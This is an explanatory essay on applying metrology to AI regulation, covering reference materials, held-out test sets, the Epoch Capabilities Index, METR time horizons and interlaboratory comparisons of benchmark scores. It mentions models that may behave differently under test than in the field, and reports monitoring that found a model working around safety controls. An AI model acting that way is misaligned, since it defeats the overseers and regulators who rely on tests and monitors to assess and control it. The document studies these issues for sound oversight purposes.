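Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. In a laboratory the car runs on rollers, so nobody needs to steer. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US and EU law already banned such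 "defeat devices", but the official test could not reveal them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with on-board measuring equipment.

The EU had been preparing on-road tests since before the scandal, and in 2017 it made them a binding part of type approval for new car models. The rules at first let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for a diesel car with a limit of 80 mg. They allowed this margin, which the EU later reduced, because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's, traffic and weather vary, and manufacturers wanted time to adapt. A car that emitted 40 times the limit would have failed even with the original margin.

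A field check on an AI model would follow the same logic, but a ban on defeat devices would probably catch few developers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device on purpose, whereas training can make a model behave differently under test without anyone intending it. A rule that capped the gap between laboratory and field results would not require proof of intent.

Getting the field result is harder. Nitrogen oxides can be measured on a road as well as in a laboratory, but customers don't normally give a model the laboratory's tasks, so ordinary use produces no comparable score. Inspectors would have to open accounts as ordinary customers and send test tasks disguised as everyday work. For hacking or biology, the filters might intervene, as Fable's do, and the inspectors would then be testing the product rather than the underlying model. To test the model, they would need an account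 without filters. The developer would have to help set up that account but be unable to tell it apart from any other afterwards.

Monitoring real use can reveal behaviour that an affordable test would probably miss. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test with 4,000 attempts would miss the behaviour about two times in three.

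Privacy limits this kind of monitoring. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read customers' conversations, which slowed the investigation of the 2025 faults, and a government inspector would presumably have even less access. After those faults, the company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. That would catch a server fault sooner, but the developer would still be checking its own product, so an authority would want to run some checks itself, from accounts the developer can't identify.

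## Frozen models and held-out test sets as reference materials

A frozen reference model and a held-out test set could each play the role in AI testing that test gas plays for breath analysers. A laboratory could use the frozen model to check a test, and it can use the held-out set, whose questions developers have never seen, to check a new model. Neither yet fully satisfies chemists' detailed rules for what makes a substance fit to serve as a reference.

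### How a bottle gets its certificate

A reference material has property values that are homogeneous, stable and well established enough for a purpose such as calibrating an apparatus, according to *ISO 33405:2024* from ANSI, the US standards institute. Laboratories also use reference materials for quality control and to compare results with each other, according to the British standards body BSI. Producers follow ISO's *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016), known as ISO 17034, which ISO has marked for revision. Its requirements are stricter for certified reference materials than for others (iTeh's *SIST EN ISO 17034:2017*, 2017). A companion guide, ISO 33405, covers the methods; its final draft is ISO's *Reference materials* (2024).

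Suppose a company wants to sell the mixture of water and alcohol that laboratories use to make test gas. It mixes one batch and fills 500 half-litre bottles. The last bottles may have lost some alcohol to evaporation, so the company measures bottles from the start, middle and end of the run to check homogeneity. It keeps others in warm and cold rooms for months and measures them again to check stability. Then it determines the alcohol concentration by a method traceable to a measurement standard.

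Each step adds uncertainty. If measuring the concentration contributes 0.3%, differences between bottles 0.2% and possible changes during storage 0.3%, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.5%. The certificate gives the value, its uncertainty, a statement of traceability and an expiry date.

The mixture in the bottle also weakens with use. Half a litre of mixture strong enough to produce gas at 0.40 mg/L contains about 515 mg of alcohol, and each litre of gas removes 0.4 mg, so the mixture is about 1% weaker after 13 litres. A laboratory can therefore calculate in advance when to change the bottle.

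A material can pass all these checks and still mislead if it isn't *commutable*, that is, if it doesn't behave in the test as real samples do. This problem is familiar in hospital laboratories, because producers often freeze-dry blood serum to preserve it, and some analysers respond differently to the processed serum than to fresh samples. Suppose two analysers agree on patients' samples but differ by 8% on the processed serum. If technicians adjust the analysers to agree on the serum, the analysers will disagree by about 8% on patients' samples. According to BSI, ISO 33405 gives only brief guidance on when producers need to assess commutability, and no technical details.

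### A frozen model by the same criteria

A frozen model easily passes the homogeneity check. Copies of its weights are identical, and a laboratory can prove this with a hash, whereas no chemical producer can prove that its samples are identical. Stability is nearly as good. The weights don't degrade, but a laboratory also needs the software that runs them, and the right processors will eventually go out of production. The authority would have to hold its own copy of the weights, so the simplest choice would be an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

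Assigning the value is harder, because a model's score depends on the test and how it is run. The certificate would have to specify something like "55.0% on version 3 of this test, with this scaffold, these time limits and this type of hardware". There is a precedent for certifying values that depend on procedure. According to ISO, certified reference materials already link measurements to conventional scales such as octane number and hardness, and the guide includes a way to assign such values through a network of competent laboratories. For example, ten laboratories could run the frozen model independently, and the authority could certify the average. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average would have a standard uncertainty of 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points.

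Commutability is the hardest criterion to meet. Suppose the frozen model is small and finishes most tasks in ten minutes, while the newest models work for five hours. A laboratory with slow servers will cut the new models off at the time limit, but the frozen model will still finish and get its usual score. The installation then passes the check even though it gives wrong results for the models a regulator cares about. An old model may also gain nothing from a tool that newer ones use well. To establish commutability, an authority could run the frozen model and several current ones in a number of installations, some with deliberate faults, and see whether their scores rise and fall together across installations. It would have to repeat this as new models came out.

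A frozen model also falls behind newer models. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry problems, in November 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had tested in June, earned 58.2% of the available credit, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%. In one problem, the model has to assemble a molecule with an 18-atom ring. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar como* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all ten answers and Sol in none. If Sol were the frozen reference and a laboratory had loaded a wrong answer key for that problem, Sol would probably still score zero on it, so the check would not reveal the error.

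An authority could keep several frozen models of different abilities and add a stronger one every year. For tasks that none of the models can solve, it could run a stored solution, a script that completes the task as the task's author intended. This run checks the target system and the grader but not the scaffold.

### Running the reference model first

A frozen model could be useful right away within its range. Suppose it has a certified score of 55.0% on a test of 200 tasks, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points. Before testing a new model, the laboratory runs the frozen one ten times on each task. The certifying laboratories used the same tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty and only run-to-run variation matters. If the variance between runs on the same task averages 0.10, the laboratory's score has a standard uncertainty of √(0.10/2,000), or 0.7 points.

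Combining 0.5 and 0.7 gives about 0.86 points, and doubling that gives a limit of 1.7. The laboratory passes if it gets between 53.3% and 56.7%. About one faultless laboratory in 20 will fail by chance, so the rules should allow a repeat.

If the laboratory gets 51%, something is probably wrong, perhaps an outdated grader or a time limit that is too short. The laboratory should find and fix the fault, then run the frozen model again. It should not add 4 points to every later score, because the same fault might lower a new model's score by 10 points or not at all. A frozen model therefore works as a check on the installation but not as a full calibration.

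The limit of 1.7 points is much tighter than the ±10 points in the earlier uncertainty budget because the check leaves out everything the laboratories share, such as the questions, the prompt wording and any weakness in the scaffold. A pass means the laboratory ran the test properly, but it is only weak evidence that the test measures hacking ability.

Cost may be an obstacle, since this check takes 2,000 attempts. Making one attempt per task would reduce that to 200, but it would also widen the limit to about 4.6 points, so the faulty laboratory's result of 51% would pass.

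### How test sets wear out

Each question in a held-out test set is a small reference material whose assigned value is the correct answer. *International Standard ISO 33406* (Davis, Possolo and colleagues, 2024) summarises ISO's guide for materials whose certified property isn't a number, such as the species of a plant. Producers who follow the guide state their "confidence" in the assigned value, optionally as a probability. A benchmark's author could similarly estimate what share of the listed answers are right and explain how they were checked.

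Unlike a bottle of alcohol, a test set degrades at a rate nobody can calculate. Some questions leak before testing begins. MedChemBench draws on 117 published papers and patents, and OpenAI can't rule out that its models had already seen them, Infobae reported. NIST's list of open questions includes how to determine the overlap between a model's training data and a test. Test questions also leak during testing, because a laboratory that tests a model through an API sends every question to the developer's servers.

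Scores can leak information too. Suppose a developer submits 20 slightly different versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 55%, and chance shifts each score independently by about 3.5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 61.5% on average. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, the developer will overstate the model's ability by more than 6 points, even without having seen any of the questions.

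To prevent this kind of wear, Scale Labs, which publishes benchmarks for the data company Scale AI, features a model only if its developer is encountering the prompts for the first time. Taken literally, this rule gives each developer one valid attempt per test set, so a regulator that wanted to test every release would need a constant supply of new questions.

A frozen reference model can't be used to detect leaked test questions because its training has ended. It will still score 55% after the questions appear online. A better method is to divide the questions at random into a working batch and a sealed batch of, say, 200 each. Suppose that a year later, a new model scores 80% on the working batch and 68% on the sealed one. The difference has a standard uncertainty of √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200), or 4.3 points, so a gap of 12 points is unlikely to be chance. However, a leak that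 raised the working score by only 5 points would probably go unnoticed, and if the test runs through an API, using the sealed batch exposes it to the API's operator.

A test set can also expire without leaking, because tasks that every model solves no longer distinguish between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) used item response theory and found that many tasks in such benchmarks were no longer informative. The remaining hard tasks still distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

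### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July 2026. The programme withholds the test data from developers, and NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it as a neutral third party. Data providers give the division an original dataset and a task, and receive measurements of leading models on that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

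According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules can take part if their model works with the programme's software interface. NIST protects the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

The programme began with three tasks that involve interpreting images. The trial counts below come from NIST's *AITE Overview* and the scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

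| Subject | What the model has to decide | Trials | Measure | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures) | Whether part of a chart shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Whether all the listed variants in a short stretch are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
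| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

These scores come from a single open-source model released in autumn 2025, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". The genome score averages the rates of two kinds of error, wrongly accepting a set of variants and wrongly rejecting one. A program that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, and the example model did worse. It would make a poor reference model for this task, since a badly broken installation might score about the same.

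AITE results will specify the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty, which is much of what a certificate needs. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases to hundreds of tests, with no dates for the later phases. For now, NIST warns against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks. None of the three tasks concerns a dangerous capability. Because the data stay at NIST, other laboratories can't use them to check their own work, as they could with a bottle of certified solution.

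### Three other ways to keep questions secret

NIST has tested face-recognition software on similar principles since 2000. Developers hand over compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs such as visa pictures and mugshots. NIST doesn't release the photographs, so it can reuse them for years. A leading language model is much harder to hand over, because it needs racks of expensive processors and its developer guards the weights closely.

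ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, accepts more risk. It tests commercial models through their APIs, so the puzzles pass through the developers' servers, and it therefore calls these sets "semi-private". It keeps separate, fully private sets for contest entries that run without an internet connection.

DualChem, released in late October 2026, tests a subject closer to what a safety law might cover. It is the first benchmark from a partnership between Scale AI and the NIST centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a given substance. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while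 the best reached about 67%. The choice of questions contributes a standard uncertainty of about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the typical and best scores.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the key was to use questions the models had never seen. But most frontier models run only on their developers' servers, so testing 30 of them has probably already sent the questions to several companies. If Scale applied its own first-encounter rule to DualChem, those companies' next models would not qualify, and the test set would have expired for most of the industry in the week it came out.

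### What a certificate would have had to catch

Test questions that are kept secret can still contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them private. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software, and automated tests check the repairs. OpenAI audited 138 of the set's 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those audited had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Models often failed those 138 problems, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the set would have flawed tests. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, are broken.

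Errors on this scale could prevent a law from ever taking effect. If 16% of the tasks reject correct work, a perfect model scores 84%, and no model could reach a legal threshold of 85%. A developer whose model scored just under the threshold would have no reason to report the problem.

A small sample would have been enough for reviewers to notice the faults. If 42% of the problems are faulty, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time. If 16% are faulty, it will include one about 83% of the time. But to support a claim that fewer than 1% are faulty, reviewers would have to check about 300 problems and find no faults.

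The harder part is recognising a faulty question. Software developers had already reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified, hence its name, and each problem came with a known solution that passed its tests. Running those solutions would not have revealed that some tests rejected other correct solutions. That flaw appeared only when someone solved the problem correctly in a different way. A certificate for software tasks should therefore require several solutions by people who haven't seen the tests. For mathematics, a second specialist should solve each problem without seeing the answer, which could take days per problem.

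Capable models make some of these faults easier to find. If every leading model gives the same "wrong" answer to a question, the answer key is worth rechecking. This doesn't help with graders that accept wrong answers, because nobody investigates a pass. It also tends to help late in a test's life. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed a second version of SWE-bench Pro on which the best model scored 99.4%. Unless the model had memorised the expected solutions, that score suggests that hardly any tasks still reject correct ones. But the top three models all scored above 99%, so the test could barely distinguish them.

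OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Reviewing the questions before release can't prevent that, so a certificate would need an expiry date and a record of every developer whose servers had received the questions.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from correcting them. One compromise would be to publish each batch when it expires. Outsiders could then look for mistakes, and the error rate they found would be a fair estimate for the batch still in use, provided the same people had written and reviewed both.

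## Tracing scores to a common scale

When an authority replaces an expired set of questions, a score of 55% on the new set may mean something different from 55% on the old one. Metrologists would trace both scores to a common reference, but the International System of Units (SI) has no unit for capability comparable to the kilogram for mass.

Traceability doesn't require an SI unit. According to a note in JCGM's entry on *metrological traceability*, the reference can also be a measurement procedure or a measurement standard. JCGM's examples of international measurement standards include the old prototype kilogram and an ampoule of chorionic gonadotrophin, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. The World Health Organization (WHO) assigned that ampoule 650 "International Units".

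### How WHO maintains a unit

Many vaccines and hormones are too complex for chemists to characterise completely, so laboratories measure their activity with biological tests, whose results vary a good deal. Laboratories correct for this by comparing every sample with a shared preparation. The UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) develops and distributes more than 90% of WHO's preparations, according to NIBSC's *Standardisation*.

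A new standard starts as a batch of material. In *Proposed First WHO International Standard for Thyroglobulin Antibodies*, Moore, Hockley and colleagues (2024) describe a standard for antibodies that doctors measure to diagnose autoimmune thyroid disease. They mixed serum from three donors with normal serum, freeze-dried the mixture in half-millilitre portions and sealed it in 1,719 glass ampoules.

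Laboratories in several countries then test the ampoules, usually by various methods. If the material has no predecessor, WHO's expert committee gives it an arbitrary value, as NIBSC explains. The contents of the ampoule then define the International Unit (IU). Suppose a laboratory dissolves a 1,000 IU ampoule in a millilitre of water and dilutes it tenfold. A patient's sample that gives the same response as this solution contains 100 IU per millilitre. Laboratories and manufacturers use the ampoules to calibrate their own working standards, which they use for daily tests.

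Stocks of a reference preparation eventually run out and have to be replaced. The previous thyroglobulin preparation dated from 1970 and had an assigned value of 1,000 IU per ampoule. To replace it, seven laboratories tested old and new ampoules side by side, using 18 methods. Moore and colleagues excluded four methods and found that the others gave estimates from 326 to 1,251 IU for the new ampoule. They averaged the estimates on a logarithmic scale, giving less weight to extreme ones, and proposed a value of 735 IU for the new ampoule, which keeps the unit the same size.

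Two of the excluded methods had failed a check called parallelism. If two samples contain the same substance at different strengths, diluting both step by step should change their readings at the same rate. If the rates differ, the apparent ratio of their strengths depends on the dilution, so the laboratory has no single ratio to report.

Strictly speaking, each replacement redefines the unit. NIBSC acknowledges that the new unit is not formally traceable to the first standard, and for this reason WHO states no uncertainty for its replacement standards. That is reasonable for a definition, but comparisons of old results with new ones are still uncertain. The 14 remaining methods typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.5. If they were a random sample of methods, the average would have a standard uncertainty of about 11%. Five replacements of that quality would raise the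 uncertainty to about 27%. WHO's *ECBS 2025 documents* (2025) include a proposal for the sixth standard for a blood-clotting factor, which would be its fifth replacement.

Laboratories can agree much more closely when they transfer a unit from one standard to the next. In *Establishing International Units (IU) and the challenges of moving to the SI*, Bristow describes 16 laboratories that compared a second growth-hormone standard with the first, all using one specified chemical method. Their results had a standard deviation of 2.7%. Growth hormone is easier to measure than a mixture of antibodies, but using the same method probably helped too.

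A shared unit works only if the tests respond to roughly the same thing. In 1988 different kinds of test gave conflicting values for a standard of follicle-stimulating hormone, which helps control fertility. WHO set the value from tests on live animals alone, and Bristow, who worked at NIBSC, calls the result "chaos". In 1997 WHO introduced a separate standard for immunoassays, the antibody-based tests that hospitals use.

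Biologists were slow to accept that metrology could help them. Bristow jokes that after a meeting with clinical chemists in 2000, they needed four years to stop seeing metrologists as enemies. WHO's 2004 rules then required each study to describe the traceability path, how well the new standard preserved the old unit, and the uncertainty. WHO (2026) replaced those rules in May.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

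Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Item response theory, described earlier for single questions, has also been applied to whole benchmarks. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

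Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to a common scale. Suppose Model X scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. The hard benchmark is then 2.2 units more difficult. If Model Y scores 73% on the hard benchmark and Model Z scores 73% on the easy one, Model Y is 2.2 units more capable than Model Z, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Model X links the benchmarks in the same way that the laboratories' side-by-side test links old and new ampoules.

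The formula has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale once set freezing water at 0 and boiling water at 100.

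The Epoch Capabilities Index uses GPT-5 as an anchor for its scale. Any laboratory can boil water to reproduce a fixed point on a temperature scale, but no outside laboratory can store a copy of GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. The anchor's reasoning effort has also varied. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150, but a later table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 150.00 to GPT-5 at high effort.

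Epoch fits all the data together, so new results can shift a model's index even if nobody has retested the model. For example, ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a score of 48% suggests an ECI of 145. If results from newer models raised the estimated difficulty by 2 points, the same 48% would suggest 147, though the model's other scores would limit the change in its index. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, such shifts are slight, but Epoch may also revisit the two anchor values. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models have done well on those benchmarks yet.

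Epoch states uncertainty as an interval relative to the anchors, which have no uncertainty by definition. The table that lists GPT-5 at 150.00 lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93, with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point. If the intervals were still that wide, a one-point lead was weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 was more capable than the model in second place.

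Epoch estimates each benchmark's noise from the scatter of its scores, but doesn't carry forward the uncertainty of each score or add an allowance for a scaffold that suits one developer's models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings and providers, which favours models that people have tested more often.

Epoch's ranking seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler item-response model to a different collection of results and got a ranking that broadly agreed with Epoch's for 74 models. But it compared only ranks, and a legal threshold needs a numerical value.

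The index also depends on capability being a single quantity. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. It therefore uses four scales instead of one. WHO made a similar choice when it gave immunoassays their own hormone standard.

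### Human working time as a reference

ECI estimates benchmark difficulty from other AI models' scores, whereas METR's time horizon uses a reference outside AI, the time people take to complete tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a logistic curve that gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))), where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

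If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model completes half of the one-hour tasks, 65% of the half-hour tasks and 14% of the eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A second model with the same 60-minute horizon but a β of 1.2 would reach 80% at about 27 minutes. The two models match at 50% success but differ widely at 80%, which is the problem WHO's parallelism check is meant to catch, so a law would have to specify the success rate.

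METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon isn't how long a model can work unattended. In the same source, one of the method's main developers says that many people overstate how precise time horizons are.

The minute is an SI-compatible unit, but the time horizon isn't traceable to the SI in any useful sense. A stopwatch can measure to the second how long one programmer took, but another might take twice as long, and no reference specifies which programmer's time to use. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly but is hard for AI models.

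The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted held-out results better than METR's.

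### Revisions to METR's scale

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, and moved to different testing software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

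METR did much of what WHO does when it replaces a standard. It re-estimated 14 models on the new suite and ran five of them on the old tasks with both sets of software, finding that the software explained little of the change in estimates. It could not re-estimate all 33 earlier models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. WHO would face the same problem if it ran out of ampoules of an old standard before comparing it with the new one.

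Most of the new values lie within the old intervals, but this is only partly reassuring because the intervals allow for a completely different draw of tasks, while the two suites share 155 tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts a slight change in the measurand, the quantity it estimates.

The link to human time is weakest at the top of the scale. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 rely on estimates.

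METR then found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a statistical fit from taking extreme values. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. It adds that modelling choices like this one affect results more as models come closer to solving the whole suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same.

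If a law had set a threshold of five hours, Claude Opus 4.5 could have crossed it without any change to the model. It would have been under the threshold on the first suite and over it on the second, and the March correction would have put it back under if that correction lowered the figure by more than 6%.

### The missing links

Both AI scales have some of what an International Unit has.

| | WHO International Unit | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
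|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Contents of a stored ampoule | Two commercial AI models | Human working time on chosen tasks |
| Link between old and new | Both ampoules tested side by side | Models that took several benchmarks | Models re-estimated on the new suite |
| Stated uncertainty | None for a replacement's value | Interval relative to the anchors | Interval for the choice of tasks and for run-to-run variation |
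| Who keeps the reference | A custodian laboratory, with a WHO committee deciding | Nobody outside the two developers | METR |

Neither scale's stated uncertainty includes errors from every step in the chain. METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, which leaves out errors in the human times. An error that made every human time 30% too short would shorten every horizon by the same proportion. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Adding a shared standard uncertainty of 30% for the human times would widen that interval to roughly 145 to 860 minutes.

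Converting one scale into the other doesn't supply the missing uncertainty. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the time horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58), and it follows METR's values fairly closely across models. For GPT-5 it gives 181 minutes, against METR's 138 on the first suite and 214 on the second. The fit is a useful check that the scales move together, but a trend across models doesn't calibrate one scale against the other.

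AI capability scales also lack a custodian. At WHO, designated custodian laboratories keep and distribute the standards, and an expert committee recommends whether to establish new ones. METR designs its own scale, runs the tests and decides on revisions. It publishes its code and data and has kept the old version available, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but skips some models because its capacity is limited. Anyone can also start a rival version of a scale. Anthropic has built its own ECI with mostly internal benchmarks, and the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to a summary entitled *Epoch AI*.

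A custodian could keep every edition of a scale, run the old and new editions side by side before each change, and publish the conversion between them with its uncertainty. JCGM's entry on traceability requires a reference to be specified with the time it was used, so a law should name the edition its threshold refers to. Otherwise a routine revision of the scale could change the legal limit.

Unlike NIBSC, the custodian could compare each new edition directly with the first, because frozen reference models with open weights don't run out. Errors would therefore not build up from one replacement to the next. Direct comparison would work only while the first models could still solve some of the new tasks. After that, the custodian would have to link the editions through a series of stronger models, and each link would add uncertainty.

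## Comparing results between laboratories

Two laboratories can use the same scale and still give the same model different scores. One may run an outdated grader or stop the model too early, and it won't notice if it sees only its own results. Metrologists look for such faults by having several laboratories measure the same thing.

### How metrologists compare laboratories

The ISO 5725 standards distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely one laboratory's results agree when it repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the laboratories, operators and equipment differ. To estimate both, organisers typically send identical samples to between eight and fifteen laboratories, and each laboratory measures them several times.

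Suppose one laboratory's repeated runs of a capability test have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(1.5² + 4²), or about 4.3 points. Only one time in 20 will two runs differ by more than about 4 points (2.8 × 1.5) if they come from the same laboratory, or by more than about 12 points (2.8 × 4.3) if they come from different laboratories. A developer that only repeats its own test will observe only the variation within its own laboratory.

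National metrology institutes use key comparisons to test whether their measurements agree. Typically, a travelling standard such as a steel weight goes from institute to institute, and each reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes how far each result lies from an agreed reference value. If a result looks odd, the organisers may ask the institute to check its arithmetic, but they don't reveal whether the value was too high or too low.

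Ordinary laboratories take proficiency tests. A provider sends every participant a sample, collects the results by a deadline and scores them. ISO/IEC 17043 contains the requirements for providers, and ISO 13528 contains the statistical methods.

### The En number

One of those statistics, the En number, compares the gap between two results with the uncertainty that the laboratories claimed:

En = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

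Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. The results agree if En is 1 or below. For example, if two post offices weigh a parcel at 10.0 ± 0.3 kg and 10.4 ± 0.4 kg, En is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If both had claimed half the uncertainty, En would be 1.6, and at least one of them would probably have misweighed the parcel or understated its uncertainty. En also exceeds 1 by chance about one time in 20, even when neither laboratory has made a mistake.

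A laboratory can pass this check easily by claiming a huge uncertainty. Providers can guard against that with a z score, which divides a laboratory's deviation from the reference value by a standard deviation the provider fixes in advance.

The formula also assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If both use the same 200 questions, an unlucky choice of questions shifts both scores equally and can't explain a gap between them. Each laboratory should then leave the choice of questions out of its uncertainty, or En will be too low.

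### Three versions of MMLU

A 2023 dispute over one benchmark showed how much a score can depend on the testing software. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard for open language models. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 49% there on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, although Meta had reported about 63%. Hugging Face investigated and explained the gap in a blog post that June. Code from the test's authors gave the model about 64%, as did a version from Stanford University. The leaderboard's lower score came from a third version, by the research group EleutherAI.

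The three programs determined the model's answer differently. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's version took the most probable next word from all possible words and marked the answer wrong if that word wasn't the right letter. EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. A model may well give B the highest probability of the four letters even when it gives the full wording of answer C a higher probability than that of answer B.

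The choice of software also changed the ranking. Falcon 40B ranked above LLaMA 65B on the leaderboard but below it with the original code. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions adds a standard uncertainty of only about 0.4 points. That is far too little to explain a gap of 15 points, and in effect the name "MMLU" covered three different measurands.

### The International Network's pilot

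Government institutes had a similar problem in their first joint exercise, in autumn 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first results differed by more than 5 points.

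The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US result of 96.4 ± 0.5%. The UK scored 94.8 ± 0.6%.

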